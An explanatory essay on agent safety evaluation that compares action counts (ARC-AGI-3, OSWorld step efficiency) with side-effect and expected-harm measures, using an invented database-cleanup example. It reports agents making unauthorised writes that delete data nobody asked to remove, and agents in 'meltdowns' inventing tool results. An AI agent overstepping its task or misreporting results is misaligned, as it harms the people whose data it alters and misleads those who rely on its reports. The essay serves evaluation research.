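# Should Agent Safety Evaluations Count Actions and Side Effects?

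## What is an agent's action, and what is a side effect?

An AI agent is an AI system that can act on its surroundings as well as produce text. It may run code, edit files, send emails or change a database, and it often takes many such steps before returning a result to the person who set the task. Developers and outside researchers test agents with evaluations, or benchmarks, which are run under controlled conditions and scored by a fixed rule. Most agent benchmarks score whether the agent finished its task. Some also score how few actions it needed, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a series of tests of machine reasoning, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that fewer actions also mean less exposure to hazards. Other researchers count what else the agent changed along the way, which is a different unit from the number of actions.

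### Agents, environments and states

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment: the position of the pieces on a board, say, or the files on a disk and their contents. At each step $t$ the agent receives some representation of the state $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ and returns a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximise over time. Leaving the rewards out, a run looks like this:

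$$S_0, A_0, S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2, \dots$$

A trace is the full record of a run, with every action and its result. What an action does depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Sutton and Barto express this as $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, a command that empties a folder does nothing if the folder is already empty, but is a disaster if the folder holds the only copy of a company's accounts.

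Agents built on language models follow the same loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, then writes a tool call, which is a request to use one of those tools. An ordinary program executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. It also cites a shorter definition by the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

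For agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, one turn of the loop has more steps. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes those of an agent called Agent S2. The agent takes a screenshot, a large model plans the next step, and a smaller model turns the plan into screen coordinates. The agent then clicks or types, and the large model inspects a new screenshot to judge whether the step worked. Only the click or keystroke changes anything on the computer. The agent also sees only part of the state. For example, a screenshot does not show that a colleague's spreadsheet depends on the file the agent is about to delete.

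### The choice of unit

The formal framework does not fix the size of an action. Sutton and Barto's examples include both the voltages that drive a robot arm and the decision to go to graduate school. In an exercise about driving, they list several possible sets of actions: muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, the torque on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They then ask readers whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one level or whether the choice is free.

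Benchmark designers have defined an action in different ways. In a game, the natural unit is a move. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a set of 305 computer tasks, a step is a short piece of code that clicks or types, and the agents' runs average 55.1 steps. When Anthropic studied how its customers use agents, it counted tool calls because it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. The company acknowledges that it therefore could not see how calls combined into longer sequences, and that agents making many small calls counted more heavily in its sample than agents making a few. An evaluator can also count only the actions that change something, or ignore steps and count whole tasks.

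Suppose an agent has to delete 1,000 files. If it clicks a bin icon beside each file in a file manager, it takes 1,000 actions. If it selects everything in the folder and presses Delete, it takes two. In a shell, a text window for typing commands to the operating system, it can delete them all with one command. It could also write a short script that calls a delete-file tool 1,000 times, which is one action or 1,000 depending on whether the evaluator counts scripts or the calls inside them. Each method completes the same task and deletes the same 1,000 files.

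Real recordings of computer use show the same thing on a smaller scale. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blind person using a screen reader, who may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted person reaches by pointing. The paper therefore describes each recording at four levels: the raw input, what it does in the interface, the method it belongs to (searching, editing) and the user's goal. People who differ at the lowest level often match at a higher one. Even the raw input depends on how it was logged. Different datasets log scrolling and pointer movement at different frequencies, so the researchers had to merge consecutive events of these kinds before comparing recordings.

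What counts as one action varies even more with language-model agents, because many of them can now write code as an action. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compares two formats. In one, the agent names a single tool at a time in JSON, a structured text format; in the other, it writes Python, with loops and conditions as needed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the circumference of a circle and the area of a square, which can make two tool calls in JSON or write one script that contains both. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* describes a budget check on 20 employees that takes either 20 round trips through the model or one script. Each of the 20 lookups inside the script still counts separately towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on use within a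 given period, so the same work can be counted as one script or as 20 lookups.

These differences affect published step counts. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 10.15 steps for CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, compared with 14.90 and 15.22 for two agents that work through the graphical interface. The three systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) provides a closer comparison because it ran the same models with and without extra tools. The tools reduced the number of steps for most models. Taking fewer steps saves time and money, but the step count is a poor measure of what the agent did to the computer, because the tasks still required the same changes.

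*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) includes this ambiguity in its formal definition, where an action may itself be a sequence $(a_1, \dots, a_k)$ of more primitive actions. For practical purposes, an action is one interaction between an agent and its environment, such as a move, click, command or tool call, and a count of actions is meaningful only if its unit is stated. The problem largely disappears within one fixed interface, where every player has the same few moves, but it returns when someone compares two interfaces or gives the agent a more powerful tool.

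### Reads, writes and side effects

A more stable distinction is between reads and writes. A read only obtains information, for example by listing a folder, searching an inbox or counting the rows in a table. A write changes the environment, for example by editing a file, sending an email or deleting a row.

Some software already labels tools along these lines. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has four such labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They record whether a tool modifies its environment, whether the modification is destructive or only adds something, whether an agent can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool reaches beyond a closed domain to outside parties. If the tool's author leaves the labels blank, each defaults to the riskiest value. The labels are only hints, so a tool labeled "read-only" could still delete files.

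Labelling whole tools is also difficult because one tool can both read and change data. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a tool that runs any query in SQL, the standard language for databases. SQL commands that begin with SELECT read data, while those that begin with DELETE change it. Unless the database blocks deletions, a list of the tools an agent used would not show which it did. An evaluator has to examine the content of each call or compare the state before and after. Reading can also cause harm. As the Model Context Protocol post notes, searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous in itself, but an agent that can read private messages, encounters text written by an attacker and can send messages out may leak what it has read.

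A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of what it was asked to achieve. In the best-known example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might damage. A side effect need not be bad, and Amodei and colleagues note that an agent need not avoid one that everybody likes. But they expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change is more likely to make those surroundings worse than better.

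*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, singles out side effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. An action is irreversible if its effect is impossible or impractical to undo; Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer. But an action can be irreversible without being a side effect, such as sending an email the user asked for. A side effect can also be easy to reverse, such as a stray temporary file that anyone can quickly delete.

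Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, counted in actions, tasks or hours. Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs. Amodei and colleagues mention an agent that can press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. Counted in actions, the exposure is one press, but the severity is enormous.

### An agent that cleans a database

Imagine a company that asks an agent to remove old customer records from its database. The database holds 50,000 customers. Of these, 4,000 have ordered nothing for seven years, and those are the ones the company means. Each customer record links to invoices in another table. The agent can run SQL commands and can send email from the company's account. Some of the things it might do are these:

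| What the agent does | Read or write | Part of the request? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the customers with no order in seven years | Read | A step towards it | Nothing to undo |
| Checks which invoices belong to them | Read | A step towards it | Nothing to undo |
| Copies the 4,000 records to a backup file | Write | No, though probably welcome | Yes, by deleting the copy |
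| Deletes the 4,000 records | Write | Yes | Only from a backup |
| Deletes customers whose last order date is blank | Write | No | Only from a backup |
| Deletes the linked invoices | Write | No | Only from a backup |
| Emails the customers that their accounts are closed | Write | No | No |

The agent can delete the 4,000 records one at a time or with a single SQL command. If it deletes them one at a time, it has 4,000 chances to make a mistake, but each mistake affects only one record. With the single command it has one chance, but if it leaves out the condition about the seven years, it deletes all 50,000 customer records. Which method is riskier depends on how likely each error is.

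Many databases can be set up so that deleting a customer automatically deletes that customer's invoices. If an agent deletes a customer from such a database, the loss of the invoices is a side effect, because the agent caused it and nobody asked for it. This is true even if the agent's command refers only to customers.

A side effect is different from a failed task. If the agent removes 3,000 of the 4,000 records and stops, it has failed without touching anything it should have left alone. If it removes all 4,000 and the invoices with them, it has completed the task but caused a side effect. If it deletes a thousand recent customers instead of a thousand old ones, it has failed and caused a side effect. Side effects also differ from deliberate misuse. If an employee tells the agent to delete records to hide a fraud, the harm lies in the request, which the agent carries out as intended. *Task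 Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on office work, makes the same distinction. The requests in its tasks are harmless, and the danger comes from an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

### Three questions, and why a task test leaves them open

There are three separate questions, which can have different answers: whether evaluations should count actions, whether they should count side effects, and whether either count should limit agents in deployment. Such a limit might make a working agent stop after 100 actions, for example, or ask a person before it deletes anything outside the customer table. An evaluator might count side effects in every test and still think a fixed cap on actions is a bad rule for a working agent, which may need 200 harmless reads to do its job.

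Passing a task test does not settle any of the three. For the database job, such a test would check that the 4,000 customers are gone from the final state. An agent would pass whether it used one command or 4,000, and it would still pass if it also deleted the invoices, unless the test's designer had thought to check them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measured how often something like this happens. Across 11 models and 201 tasks, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also contained a write the user had not authorised, which the paper calls collateral damage. That figure includes tasks with ambiguous instructions, where the agent should have asked a question and there was no real goal to check. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%, which is fairer for finished work.

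A pass or fail result doesn't give a company enough information to decide whether to deploy an agent. A tester can restore a practice database from a copy in a few minutes, so a wrong deletion there does almost no harm. Before the company gives the agent access to its real records, it has to know whether a backup exists, which tables the agent's account can change, and how much harm losing those tables would do.

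## How do benchmarks score agents by the number of actions they take?

Most benchmarks that score action efficiency test whether an agent completes a task, then lower its score if it took too many actions. Some designers do this to measure how quickly an agent learns, and others to measure how long a user has to wait. The ARC Prize Foundation also gives risk as a reason for doing this in ARC-AGI-3.

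### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small, purpose-built video games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them and keeps the other 110 for testing. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and the game waits until the player moves. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or, in some games, uses Undo to return the game to its previous state. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), ARC Prize added Undo because players of an early version asked for it.

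Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. AI models learn from their prompt only that they are playing a game, that they should try to win, and how to reply. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players must experiment to learn what each key does and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

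*ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as a turn in which the agent submits a command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. Every turn shows the player the whole grid, so looking takes no separate action. Players do have to use actions to learn the rules, which ARC Prize calls exploration, before they can carry out a plan, which it calls execution, and the count includes both. An agent that explores by trial and error therefore uses a very large number of actions. The winner of a 2025 preview competition began one game with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing, and it used 255,964 actions in all.

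### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level $\ell$ that the agent completes, the scorer divides the human baseline $h_\ell$, the number of actions a typical successful player needed, by the agent's own count $a_\ell$, and squares the result:

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 has a ratio of one half and a level score of 25%, while an agent that takes 100 has a level score of 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula above is from *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer. *ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

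An agent reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize wanted the cap to stop one odd level from dominating a game's score, such as a level where people need 20 actions but an agent finds a two-action exploit.

The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

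$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell}\right)$$

The first term caps the game score based only on how many levels the agent finished. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15. If an agent finishes four levels, their weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so its game score cannot exceed 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

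ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, because a full evaluation of a large model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. This has little effect on the agent's score, since a level completed at that point would have scored only 4%.

### Why ARC Prize counts actions

*ARC-AGI-3* treats intelligence as efficiency, so if two systems solve the same problem, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. It lists the resources as data, time, compute and risk, and describes risk as the chance that an action brings "death" in the game, lost progress or wasted energy. It then makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to use the number of actions as a single measure of all four.

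The paper argues that this measure penalises brute force, allows a direct comparison between people and machines, and accounts for both data and risk. Its whole argument about risk is one sentence: "Fewer actions naturally translate to lower exposure to environmental hazards." The paper cites the preview competition and a large human study as evidence for the first two advantages, but has no comparable evidence for the third. Deaths and lost progress affect the score only through the extra actions an agent needs to recover. Whether fewer actions mean less risk for agents outside these games depends on how likely each action is to do harm, and how much.

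ARC Prize gives a narrower explanation in its more recent *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It says that action efficiency measures how much experience of an environment an agent needed, and contrasts this with the cost of the computation. This claim is about learning and does not depend on whether the actions were dangerous.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. By November, several scored above 97%. The rise came partly from better models and partly from a change in the harness, the software around a model that determines what it remembers between turns and which tools it can use.

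| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra did much better with these additions, scoring 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair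 comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

OpenAI had already objected in July that the standard harness discarded its model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, in reply, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided the settings and cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both harnesses, with the results labeled separately. The score therefore measures a model together with its harness, which is also what a company deploys.

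The newest results are close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result. Smaller models still do badly. For example, Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored 2.55%.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

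A low action count on a single level is weaker evidence that the agent has understood the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and found models that spent their moves testing a wrong theory, often because they mistook the game for something like Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered.

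### Criticisms and rule changes

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among about ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. Critics objected that ordinary people would fall well short of 100% on a test meant to measure ordinary human ability. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest count out of reach, so the second-lowest count partly reflected luck. It also reports that some players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still scored below 100% overall, because the cap gave them no credit for the margin.

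The baseline for each level is now the upper median of the action counts from people who completed it. If five people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best count. It is also the third-best if four complete it, because that is the higher of the two middle counts. The cap also rose to 115%. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they explain little of the later rise in AI scores.

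The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed the level. Only 2 of 14 people finished the public game bp35, and only 2 of 12 finished sp80. When Astra beats the "median human" on the last levels of such games, it is beating the median of a small and probably rather able group.

Another complaint about the squaring is that very different agents can get the same low score. An agent that finishes only the first level of a five-level game, in the same number of actions as the human baseline, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes nearly four times as many actions as the baseline also scores about 6.7%. ARC Prize defends the squaring on the grounds that, without it, an agent that took twice the human number of actions would still get half marks, which it considers too generous. That is a reason to penalise waste heavily, but it does not answer the complaint.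 Publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would answer it by showing how far each agent got.

The cap hides differences between the most efficient agents. An agent reaches it by using 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so most of Astra's 51.7% reduction in actions adds nothing to its score. *Tycho* (2026), which tests several versions of an agent for these games, therefore also reports action counts. One version used 57.2% of the baseline actions on the levels it completed, but another completed four more levels. *VISTA* also reports total actions, to distinguish runs with equal scores.

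Another criticism is that the count leaves out reasoning. A model can try a hundred moves in its reasoning, or in a program, and submit only the best. ARC Prize saw Astra do this in a more permissive harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize notes that its human players had no such tools, and it reports these runs separately.

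Action counts leave out an agent's reasoning, which ARC Prize addresses by publishing the cost of each run beside the score. Astra's best run cost US$18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Leaving out reasoning is easier to defend in a safety evaluation, because thinking about a move does not change anything in the environment.

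### Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long counted interactions for a different purpose, to measure how much practice a learner needs. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) measures sample efficiency by how well an algorithm performs after a small, fixed number of interactions. The standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 interactions with each of 26 old video games, or a little under two hours of play. The result is usually given on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1:

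$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes to reach a set goal, while Atari 100k measures how well an agent performs after a set number of actions. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) instead proposes dividing the score by the number of video frames used in training. It argues that some record results depended too much on the amount of training. By its conversion, 200 million frames equal 38.5 days of continuous play, and 100 billion equal 52.7 years, which was longer than Atari games had existed.

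Agents improved quickly on this measure. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) described an agent that reached a human-level aggregate score within the 100,000 steps. With two hours of play, it roughly matched what an older algorithm called DQN had achieved with 256 hours. At the time, no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more data.

Like ARC-AGI-3, sample-efficiency scores don't count the computation between moves. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares three agents trained on the same number of frames of the game Breakout. Training took 17, 27 and 75 hours on the same type of graphics card, but a sample-efficiency score would treat the three as using equal resources.

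Learning from fewer samples can matter for safety when a robot trains on real equipment, because every practice run could break something. In Atari, a learner that loses all its lives just starts a new game, and the benchmark counts the amount of practice but not the losses.

### Step efficiency for computer-use agents

For agents that operate a computer, the usual reason to count steps is delay. Abhyankar and colleagues found that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they expected a person with basic computer skills to do in under 30 seconds. Calls to large models took up most of the time, and later steps took longer because each prompt included the history of all earlier steps.

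They worked out the shortest sequence of steps they could find for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. For a completed task, their score is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, without squaring, so an agent that takes 12 steps where a person needs six gets 50% (ARC-AGI-3 would give 25%). Failed tasks get zero. They then multiply the average by a penalty for effort wasted on failures:

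$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{t_{\text{human}}}{t_{\text{agent}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 if it did not, $\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps in failed runs, and $S$ is the step cap. If failed runs use half the permitted steps on average, the whole score is halved. The best of the 16 agents completed 41.4% of tasks but scored 15.6%. Its score fell to 9.6% when a series of actions that needs only one screenshot, such as clicking on a field, typing and pressing Enter, counted as a single human step.

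The failure penalty favours an agent that gives up quickly over one that keeps trying. This makes sense as a way to discourage long waits. One agent, asked to make Bing the default search engine, spent 27 minutes stuck in a loop, clicking in the wrong part of the window. But the formula ignores the state in which a failed run leaves the computer. An agent that deleted a settings file and gave up after three steps would get a smaller penalty than one that clicked harmlessly 50 times.

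*UI-CUBE* (2025) also compares agents with people, and found that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps on simple tasks. It too gives computing costs and waiting times as the reason extra steps matter. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses no human baseline. Each of its 200 long web tasks has a checklist, and an agent's efficiency is the share of the checklist it satisfies per step. The best result was 1.15%, for GPT-5.4, which is better than it sounds because a perfect run of 50 steps would score only 2%.

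Dividing by steps can also rank a weaker agent above a stronger one. GPT-5.4-mini fully completed 10.5% of the *Odysseys* tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5%. But GPT-5.4-mini had the higher efficiency, 1.12% against 1.06%, because it took about half as many steps.

### What a mistake costs in these tests

Some ARC-AGI-3 games contain hazards, such as a limited number of lives. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that when an attempt fails, the game shows a game-over state, and a reset starts the level again. The reset counts as one action, and completed levels stay completed. The agent can therefore recover from every loss by taking more actions, but those actions lower its score. Within such a game, the action count is a reasonable measure of the effect of mistakes, because their only effect is to require more actions.

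ARC Prize says that the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope" and that its games have deterministic, closed-ended rules. Nobody owns anything on the grid, and nothing that happens there affects anyone after the game ends. OSWorld tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a tester can restore. *Odysseys* sends agents to live websites, where some tasks involve putting goods in a shopping cart, but its efficiency score uses only the checklist and the number of steps.

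An agent working in a company's database can do lasting damage without taking extra actions. If the command that deletes old customers also deletes their invoices, the action count does not change.

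## Does taking fewer actions mean causing less risk?

Taking fewer actions lowers an agent's risk if its actions are all about equally dangerous. When an agent works in a database, though, a few writes account for nearly all the danger, and the agent does many of its reads to make those writes safer.

### The exposure model

Suppose every action causes harm with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before it. Each action is then harmless with probability $1-p$, and $n$ actions in a row are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one harm is what remains:

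$$P(\text{any harm}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance of any harm is 1.0% for 10 actions, 4.9% for 50, 18.1% for 200 and 63.2% for 1,000. An agent that finishes in 50 actions instead of 200 therefore cuts this chance by almost three quarters.

When the chance of any harm is small, it is close to $np$, so doubling the number of actions roughly doubles the risk. When $np is larger, it is still the expected number of harms, but it is no longer close to the chance of any harm, which cannot pass 100%. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal. The paper considers a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers per day is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%.

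The model fits best where an agent cannot tell dangerous actions from safe ones. In an unfamiliar game with hidden traps, any move might be fatal, so a player who finds the exit in 20 moves has taken less risk than one who needs 100. The same is true of a robot exploring an unfamiliar building. *ARC-AGI-3* says that every action carries a cost in "embodied or game-based scenarios" like these.

By contrast, an agent with a database can distinguish a command that counts rows from one that deletes them, and it can run the first to avoid a mistake with the second. A formula for its risk therefore has to give each action its own probability and severity of harm.

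### Expected harm

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and railways faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage.

Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the results gives the expected harm. For an agent that takes $n$ actions, let $p_i$ be the probability that action $i$ causes harm and $d_i$ the average damage if it does. Then

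$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, d_i$$

The unit of expected harm depends on how the analyst measures damage and probability. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives an example with damage in euros and probability per year, so expected harm is in euros per year. For an agent, dollars per task is often more convenient.

An agent's total risk is the number of actions it takes multiplied by the average risk per action. If two agents have the same average, the one that takes fewer actions is safer. But if one agent takes five times as many actions as the other, and each carries a fiftieth of the risk of the other's actions, its total risk is a tenth of the other's.

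Kaplan and Garrick thought expected harm was an inadequate definition of risk. They called "probability times consequence" misleading because a likely small loss and an unlikely disaster count as equal whenever the products match. Their definition keeps the whole list of scenarios, probabilities and consequences, or a curve drawn from it that gives the probability of damage greater than any chosen amount. Expected harm is only the mean of that curve, but it is good enough for comparing two agents that could cause the same kind of loss.

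### Two agents delete old customer records

Suppose the company that wants 4,000 old customer records removed would lose $100,000 if the wrong records were deleted. The figures here are invented. Agent A takes five actions. It does four quick reads and then the deletion, with a 2% chance of deleting the wrong records. Agent B takes 25 actions, of which 24 are harmless checks, such as counting the matching customers, looking at those with no order date and testing its deletion condition as a search before using it to delete. Its deletion has a 0.2% chance of removing the wrong records. A typical person needs ten actions.

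| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5 | 25 |
| ARC-style level score | 115% | 16% |
| Chance of harm if every action carried a 0.1% risk | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Actual chance of harm | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss | $2,000 | $200 |

Agent A used half as many actions as a human, so it gets the maximum score. Agent B used two and a half times as many as a human and gets 16%. The exposure model also favours A, by a factor of five, when it assumes that every action carries the same risk, although A is ten times riskier.

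*ARC-AGI-3* counts only inputs that affect the state of the environment, so it would not count a database read. Under that rule, each agent has taken one action, and they tie even though one poses ten times the risk of the other.

Another objection is that reads carry some risk, since an agent might leak what it reads or slow the database down for everyone else. Suppose each read has a small chance $c$ of causing an equally severe loss. Agent B makes 20 more reads than A, but its deletion is 1.8 percentage points less likely to cause a loss. B is therefore still safer as long as $20c$ is below 1.8%, which means $c$ must be below 0.09%. That limit is nearly half the risk of B's deletion.

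Kaplan and Garrick treat awareness of a danger as a safeguard. A driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't, though the hole is the same. Checking the database reduces risk in the same way, because the agent learns that 600 customers have a blank order date before it writes a condition that would delete them.

A backup reduces the severity of a mistake without changing its probability. If agent A first copies the customer table, a wrong deletion might cost $1,000 in staff time instead of $100,000, which lowers agent A's expected loss from $2,000 to $20. But the copy is an extra action and an extra write, so an evaluator who measured risk by counting either one would conclude that the backup had increased it.

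A long run can also be a sign of trouble. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-source models through 396 tasks and looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts repeating the same tool calls or inventing their results. The most capable models melted down in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious strategies. An agent in a meltdown may take 25 actions to delete some records, the same number as agent B, so an evaluator would have to read the trace to tell which agent was checking carefully.

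### Rare disasters, bundled actions and clustered errors

Even a measure that includes severity can hide differences that matter to users. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) computes an agent's safety score as one minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, and the average severity when it does, on a scale up to 1. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of its tasks scores 97.5%, the same as one that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) in 2.5% of its tasks, though a company might be willing to use only the first.

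Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models. The newest had markedly fewer violations on simulated customer-service work, where the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. Serious violations were rare, but the researchers still keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

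Rare disasters also make expected harm hard to measure. Statisticians describe losses like these as heavy-tailed. If an agent has a one-in-100,000 chance per task of causing a $10 million loss, its expected loss is $100 per task. But a tester who runs it on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such loss and estimating the expected loss at zero. In the other 1% of cases, the tester sees at least one and estimates $10,000 or more per task, which is at least 100 times the true figure.

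Bundling many changes into one action can reduce the number of actions while increasing the expected harm. Suppose the agent deletes the 4,000 customers one at a time, with a 0.1% chance of picking the wrong record each time. It has a 98.2% chance of making at least one mistake, but it should lose only about four records by accident. Now suppose it uses a single command, with a 0.1% chance of leaving out the condition about the seven years. That mistake would destroy the 46,000 records the company wanted to keep, so the expected accidental loss is 46 records, more than ten times as many as with separate deletions.

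The exposure model also assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. Khanal and colleagues start from the same assumption, then point out that errors within a run are positively correlated because a confused agent tends to stay confused. If the agent uses the wrong column for the date of the last order, every command that relies on that date will be wrong.

Clustering concentrates harmful actions in fewer runs without changing their expected number. Consider 1,000 runs of 50 actions each, in which 0.1% of all actions do harm. That is 50 harmful actions. If they occur independently, about 49 runs contain at least one. If they come in groups of ten, because an agent that goes wrong keeps going wrong, only five runs do. The exposure model would then overstate the chance that a run does any harm, and understate the damage in a harmful run, each by a factor of about ten.

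Correlated errors weaken safeguards too. If an agent and a second agent checking its work each miss 1% of mistakes, both would miss only one mistake in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents using the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying such rates. If the second agent always missed the same mistakes as the first, its check would catch nothing the first had missed.

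### Harms that add up, and the choice of denominator

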